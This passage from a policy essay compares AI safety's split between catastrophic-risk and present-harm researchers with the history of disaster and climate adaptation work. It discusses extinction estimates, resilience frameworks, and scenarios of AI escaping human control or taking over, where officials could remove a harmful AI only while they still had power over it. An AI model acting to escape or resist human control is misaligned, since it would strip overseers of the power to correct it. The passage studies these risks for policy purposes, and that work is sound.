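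### The charge of dilution

Catastrophic-risk researchers fear the opposite, that a definition of safety broad enough to include everything will leave little room for the worst outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, came to prefer the clumsy phrase "AI notkilleveryoneism" because people had begun to use "safety" and "alignment" for so many other things.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the most uncompromising version of the underlying view. They argue that developers do not know how to give a superhuman system goals compatible with human survival, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. On this view, bias audits, privacy rules and transparency reports could all succeed without making extinction any less likely. A government that adopted them might even relax, believing it had dealt with AI safety.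 Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent rather than near certainty can share this concern, because officials have limited time and tend to choose tasks they can finish.

A loose definition also lets companies count ordinary improvements as safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore report progress on safety simply by releasing a more capable model. This also affects present-harm work, because a benchmark that tracks general ability is a poor measure of whether a model treats people fairly.

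Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), proposing that AI safety should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Funders would then have to compare projects on their merits instead of excluding some by definition. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that tying the field to existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI will cause extinction, and may lead others with the same doubts to resist safety measures.

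The broad definition suits a research field better than an institution with a fixed budget. A journal can publish papers on privacy without rejecting papers on loss of control, but an institute with 100 staff that takes on ten new subjects must take people off the old ones. Comparing the subjects on their merits would not settle which ones should get staff, because the two communities disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against an injustice that is certain. Catastrophic-risk researchers could accept a broad definition more easily if the institute also guaranteed a minimum number of staff for the extreme risks.

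### When separation works

The argument for keeping the two communities separate is strongest in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but warn that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of enquiry. If two teams each miss one dangerous model in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If they use the same data and assumptions, they may miss exactly the same models, in which case the second team catches nothing the first missed.

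The dispute over Madagascar shows the benefit of working independently. Rigden and colleagues used different rainfall data and a different definition of drought from the earlier team, and so found a change in the timing of the rains that the annual totals could not show. They also read the earlier study closely and explained why they disagreed with it. Independent work is much less useful when nobody compares the results, and most AI papers never discuss the other field's positions.

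Separation can also protect the weaker community. According to Natoli's review for the IFRC, before the 2000s many people saw discussion of adaptation as a "distraction" from the more urgent work of cutting emissions. Adaptation nevertheless gained its own committee, plans and funds, all connected to the climate treaty. It needed money and duties that emissions specialists could not easily take away, but not a separate treaty.

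American disaster policy illustrates the risk of merging without such protection. The Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency after September 11, gave priority to terrorism. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people, and the agency's response was widely condemned as slow and disorganised. Failed levees and late evacuation orders were also to blame, so the merger was at most one cause. Congress still considered the merger enough of a problem to pass a law in 2006 that returned preparedness work to the agency and required the department to keep the agency distinct.

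In AI, which community is weaker depends on the setting. Private donors favour catastrophic-risk work, and the safety institutes in London and Washington cut work on bias or fairness first. Present-harm researchers therefore have good reason to avoid joining a safety institute unless a law or contract protects their part of it. A catastrophic-risk team inside a consumer protection agency would need similar protection, because its work on a disaster that has never happened would compete with thousands of complaints about existing products.

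The last argument for separation is that it keeps disagreements visible. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and a joint statement could hide this behind a phrase such as "serious present and future risks" that everyone could sign but that is too vague to help officials. A minister would learn more from two statements, each with its own estimate and reasons. The IPCC's glossary on extreme events did something similar on a small scale when it kept two meanings of "mitigation" and labelled both.

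Open disagreement is useful only while some people still listen to the other side. Bristow and colleagues point to the value of "surprising validators", people a group trusts who vouch for a claim it would normally reject. A critic of extinction forecasts who warned that a particular model was dangerous would probably persuade more present-harm researchers than another warning from a safety institute. If every researcher had to choose a camp, there would be fewer such people.

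Governments that keep disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation separate also need enough staff for each and a way to pass information between them. Bangladesh, which cut cyclone deaths without merging its ministries, had the staff and volunteers. Small Philippine towns have too few planners, so separation mostly gives them more paperwork.

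## Where the comparison fails

Disaster and climate specialists competed over money, vocabulary and rank, but they agreed that floods kill people and that a warmer climate would cause more floods in many places. The two AI communities have no such agreement about catastrophe. AI risk also differs from disaster and climate risk in what protective work tries to change, who creates the danger, how fast it develops and how much experience anyone has of it.

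### Dispute over how likely catastrophe is

AI specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster, whereas few of the people who deny climate change run disaster or adaptation programmes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI leads to disaster for humanity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.9 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at less than 0.01 percent. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report, said 20 percent. Some meant extinction and others meant humanity permanently losing power, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a ten-thousand-fold difference.

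Estimates also depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees of a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. Their average estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' average of 16.2 percent.

The dispute over the chance of extinction from AI makes it hard to divide a joint budget by expected losses. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than die on the world's roads in a year, while a 10 percent chance means 800 million. No compromise between these figures would satisfy both sides. The dispute also limits what a joint report like SREX could achieve, because SREX dealt with events that had already happened.

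Opinion among specialists may be shifting. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a large share, but still far from the agreement climate scientists reached about warming.

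The case for no-regrets measures still holds despite this dispute, because it doesn't depend on agreement about probabilities. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies the idea to AI that automates AI research. One of its criteria is that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. This tends to rule out expensive measures, such as an enforced pause, that the most worried specialists consider necessary.

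### Preventing the hazard or living with it

Disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation mainly reduce exposure and vulnerability, because nobody can stop an earthquake and adaptation planners leave the warming itself to emissions policy. Researchers working on catastrophic AI risk mainly try to prevent the hazard, for example by making models refuse dangerous requests, testing them before release or asking governments to limit the most powerful ones. Like adaptation planners, they look ahead, but their work is closer to cutting emissions.

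*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the same parallel. It compares changing what AI systems can do, or who can get them, with cutting emissions, and compares adjusting the rest of society with climate adaptation.

Climate policy handled the relation between prevention and adaptation badly for years. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, climatexai, a climate practitioner, recalls that campaigners long equated adaptation with defeatism. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", though he had dropped that view by 2008. Adaptation has also continued to receive less funding than prevention, with 27 percent of climate finance according to an OECD estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues. climatexai warns that AI safety could make the same mistake by treating technical alignment as the only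 serious work.

The parallel with emissions also has limits. Warming rises roughly in step with total carbon dioxide emissions, so a country that halves its emissions helps even if others do nothing. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, the danger might fall only a little even when nine out of ten developers are careful. According to the essay, AI might still be easier to control than climate change, because it has a handful of leading companies rather than billions of emitters, but its benefits make restraint much harder to argue for.

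These differences weaken the case for merging agencies. Even the Pacific islands' regional framework kept emissions cuts separate from its joint goal on disasters and adaptation. Engineers who try to keep a model under control and lawyers who help people challenge wrongful benefit decisions may also have little daily work in common. Joint planning is still worthwhile, because a society needs more protection against the harms that prevention fails to stop.

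### Societal adaptation to advanced AI

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation to AI as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. They note that much work on less capable systems already does this, whereas work on advanced AI focuses on changing the systems. Their proposal would therefore bring catastrophic-risk researchers closer to methods familiar in work on present harms.

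Control over capabilities will probably become less practical as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least 4.6 million dollars of computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators would eventually have to monitor very small developers, perhaps even individuals. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and safeguards that block terrorists' access to knowledge of viruses also block medical students' access.

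Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages: development of a capability, its diffusion, a dangerous use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. The table gives their two clearest examples. In one, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's files. In the other, institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI.

| Type of adaptation | Deceptive emails | Loss of control over decisions |
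|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the dangerous use harder or costlier | Hide staff contact details | Restrict automation in high-stakes work until systems prove trustworthy |
| Defence: stop the use from causing initial harm | Train staff and limit access to sensitive files | Require human oversight, audit decisions and protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy: limit the damage that follows | Plant false documents among the real ones | Remove harmful AI decision-makers and share incident reports |

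A society would also have to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. Climate planners use a similar cycle, but AI changes faster than the climate and often causes harm less directly.

Later researchers have tried to measure this capacity. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues drew on disaster studies, including UNDRR's account of vulnerability, to propose scoring a country on its vulnerability to AI-related risks, its ability to cope with a shock, and its longer-term policies. In a trial on Australia, they found gaps in medical stockpiles and in screening purchases of dangerous materials. But they could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined an adequate level.

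Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading model's first dangerous capability and the point at which criminals can get that capability cheaply. Defenders can use this time to patch systems or prepare vaccines, and governments can lengthen it by delaying open release. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. An 18-month vaccine programme would fit into Toner's buffer but not into a gap of a few months.

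Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should invest in resilience now and avoid heavy restrictions on models. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders have benefited from these tools too. The example transfers poorly to biology, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

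Support for resilience now extends beyond specialists in AI safety. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for making it a core part of national AI strategy. The International AI Safety Report draws on disaster risk reduction to argue for resilience, but finds little research on how well the same measures work against AI risks.

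### Harm that leaves nobody to adapt

The strongest objection to adaptation is that some outcomes rule it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, *p*, from the chance *Q* that humanity avoids an existential outcome if one happens. The chance of suffering both the catastrophe and the existential outcome is then:

p × (1 − Q)

If *p* is 10 percent and *Q* is 90 percent, the result is 1 percent. Either halving *p* or raising *Q* to 95 percent lowers it to 0.5 percent. Prevention and resilience are interchangeable in this example only because *Q* can rise. For an event that kills everyone, *Q* is zero by definition, and no stockpile or recovery plan can raise it. The paper therefore concludes that biological extinction has to be prevented.

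Toner limits her argument in the same way. She writes that people have long experience of criminals acquiring better tools but none of machines smarter and more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI takeover. The remedy Bernardi and colleagues suggest for loss of control has a similar weakness, because officials can remove a harmful AI decision-maker only while they still have power over it.

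The disaster field's emphasis on vulnerability remains sound for fraud, cyberattacks and many pandemics, where survivors can recover. It also applies to harms that accumulate slowly, if people act before their institutions weaken. It offers little against a sudden and complete loss of control over AI, so catastrophic-risk researchers have good reason to keep prevention first for that danger.

### A hazard with owners

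In AI, a few companies build the most capable systems, control access to them and pay for part of the safety research. No company produces cyclones, and although disaster agencies deal with dam owners, chemical plants and builders on flood plains, they seldom depend on such firms for research or for access to the hazard.

These companies also pass on much of the risk. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible for acting. The study calls this a form of moral hazard, in which those best placed to reduce a danger are not the most exposed to it. The International AI Safety Report notes that developers bear only some of the potential costs, that they have limited incentives to invest in resilience, and that known spending on resilience is small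 compared with investment in AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this might equally be a drawback. A town has nobody to charge for an earthquake, but a hospital that must strengthen its defences because a new model finds software flaws could reasonably ask the model's developer to contribute to the cost. The communities working on present and catastrophic AI risk could both make that demand.

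Companies also have ties to the measurement of resilience. One of the four people behind the capacity framework worked at GitHub when they contributed, and another worked at its owner, Microsoft, although the paper presents the views as their own. One of its suggested indicators of a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of GitHub users. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, a 2026 paper, extends the framework to cover what companies contribute.

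Some people inside AI companies want outside restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports similar appeals from executives.

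The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre lasted because it had a strong parent organisation, a lesson that needs the most care when applied to AI. A go-between body housed in an AI company might be durable and well funded, but it would struggle to criticise its host. Such a body should still have a permanent home if that home is a university, a regulator or an international organisation with secure access to company records.

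### Decades against months

The IPCC's member governments approved the SREX summary 38 months after Norway and the UN disaster secretariat had proposed the report, and many researchers were still using the older definitions long afterwards. Tonga went more than two years between joint plans. These delays did harm, but the cyclones of 2018 were still much like those of 2015.

AI can change faster than a scientific panel can assess it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A panel that started work in March and kept to the timetable of SREX, the IPCC's special report on extreme events and disasters, would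 publish in May 2029. One test measures one kind of reasoning and is weak evidence about danger, but a finding that AI "cannot yet" do something may be out of date before its review is finished.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy specialists about AI up to 2035, and only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up.

Speed weakens the case for any strategy that needs a new treaty, ministry or vocabulary before work can start. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI spreads slowly through workplaces, which have to reorganise around it, while an attacker can use a new capability at once. Officials may therefore have longer to agree on rules about jobs than on rules about cyberattacks.

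Forecast-based finance suits fast change better, because agencies settle the terms in advance. Governments could likewise agree now on what they will do when a model passes a particular test of hacking or biological skill, such as fund repairs to hospital networks. Choosing the threshold would be the hard part, because nobody has a record linking test scores to later harm.

### No record to learn from

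Bangladesh's cyclones came often enough for officials to see which shelters filled and which warnings people ignored. People preparing for an unprecedented catastrophe get no such feedback, and years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has the same probability every year and does not occur for ten years, that probability could still be as high as about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The probability of an AI catastrophe is unlikely to stay the same, because the systems keep changing.

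Expert judgement is an imperfect substitute for observed frequencies. The study of 24 AI risks reports a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 under business as usual (interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent). The study cautions that such figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval shows the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, so the true chance could easily lie outside it.

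People also learn less from experience than they hope. The climate practitioner's essay lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 among disasters that did not lead to change in proportion to the problem. It agrees with the writer Roman Krznaric that a crisis brings rapid change only when there is also a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. The essay describes the familiar sequence of shock, reassurance and fading news coverage after the Hugging Face break-in. But at least one government, California's, kept up the pressure by filing a lawsuit in November.

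This difference weakens the comparison most when it comes to testing whether protections work. Disaster agencies' habit of recording small events and rehearsing large ones is still worth copying. A rehearsal can reveal practical gaps, such as nobody having the phone number of the model's developer, even though it cannot show that a country would survive an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

### The limits of one case

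The history of disaster and adaptation work is one unusual case. Much of the detail comes from small countries that depend on aid, where one donor's withdrawal can end a programme. Tonga's gap between plans may reflect that dependence more than integration, so it is an uncertain guide to what would happen to a tax-funded American or European AI agency. Governments have also tried to join human and animal health services, and safety and security at nuclear plants. A study of several such pairs would show which problems recur.

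The evidence is also stronger for warning systems and early cash payments than for merged ministries, partly because their effects are easier to measure. Christian and colleagues could randomly assign hundreds of villages to early or late payment, but nobody can randomly assign countries to have one ministry or two. The lack of proof that mergers protect people is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

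Donors and the organisations they fund also produced much of the record. The Red Cross federation evaluated its own mangrove planting, the UN Development Programme reported how many of its own project's posts had survived, and USAID paid for part of Tonga's progress report. Evaluators can still be honest, but their contracts usually end with the project, so the failure of an integration effort that fades five years later may go unreported.

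Reports of failure deserve scrutiny too. Tonga's climate division described its own weaknesses in an application for money to fix them.
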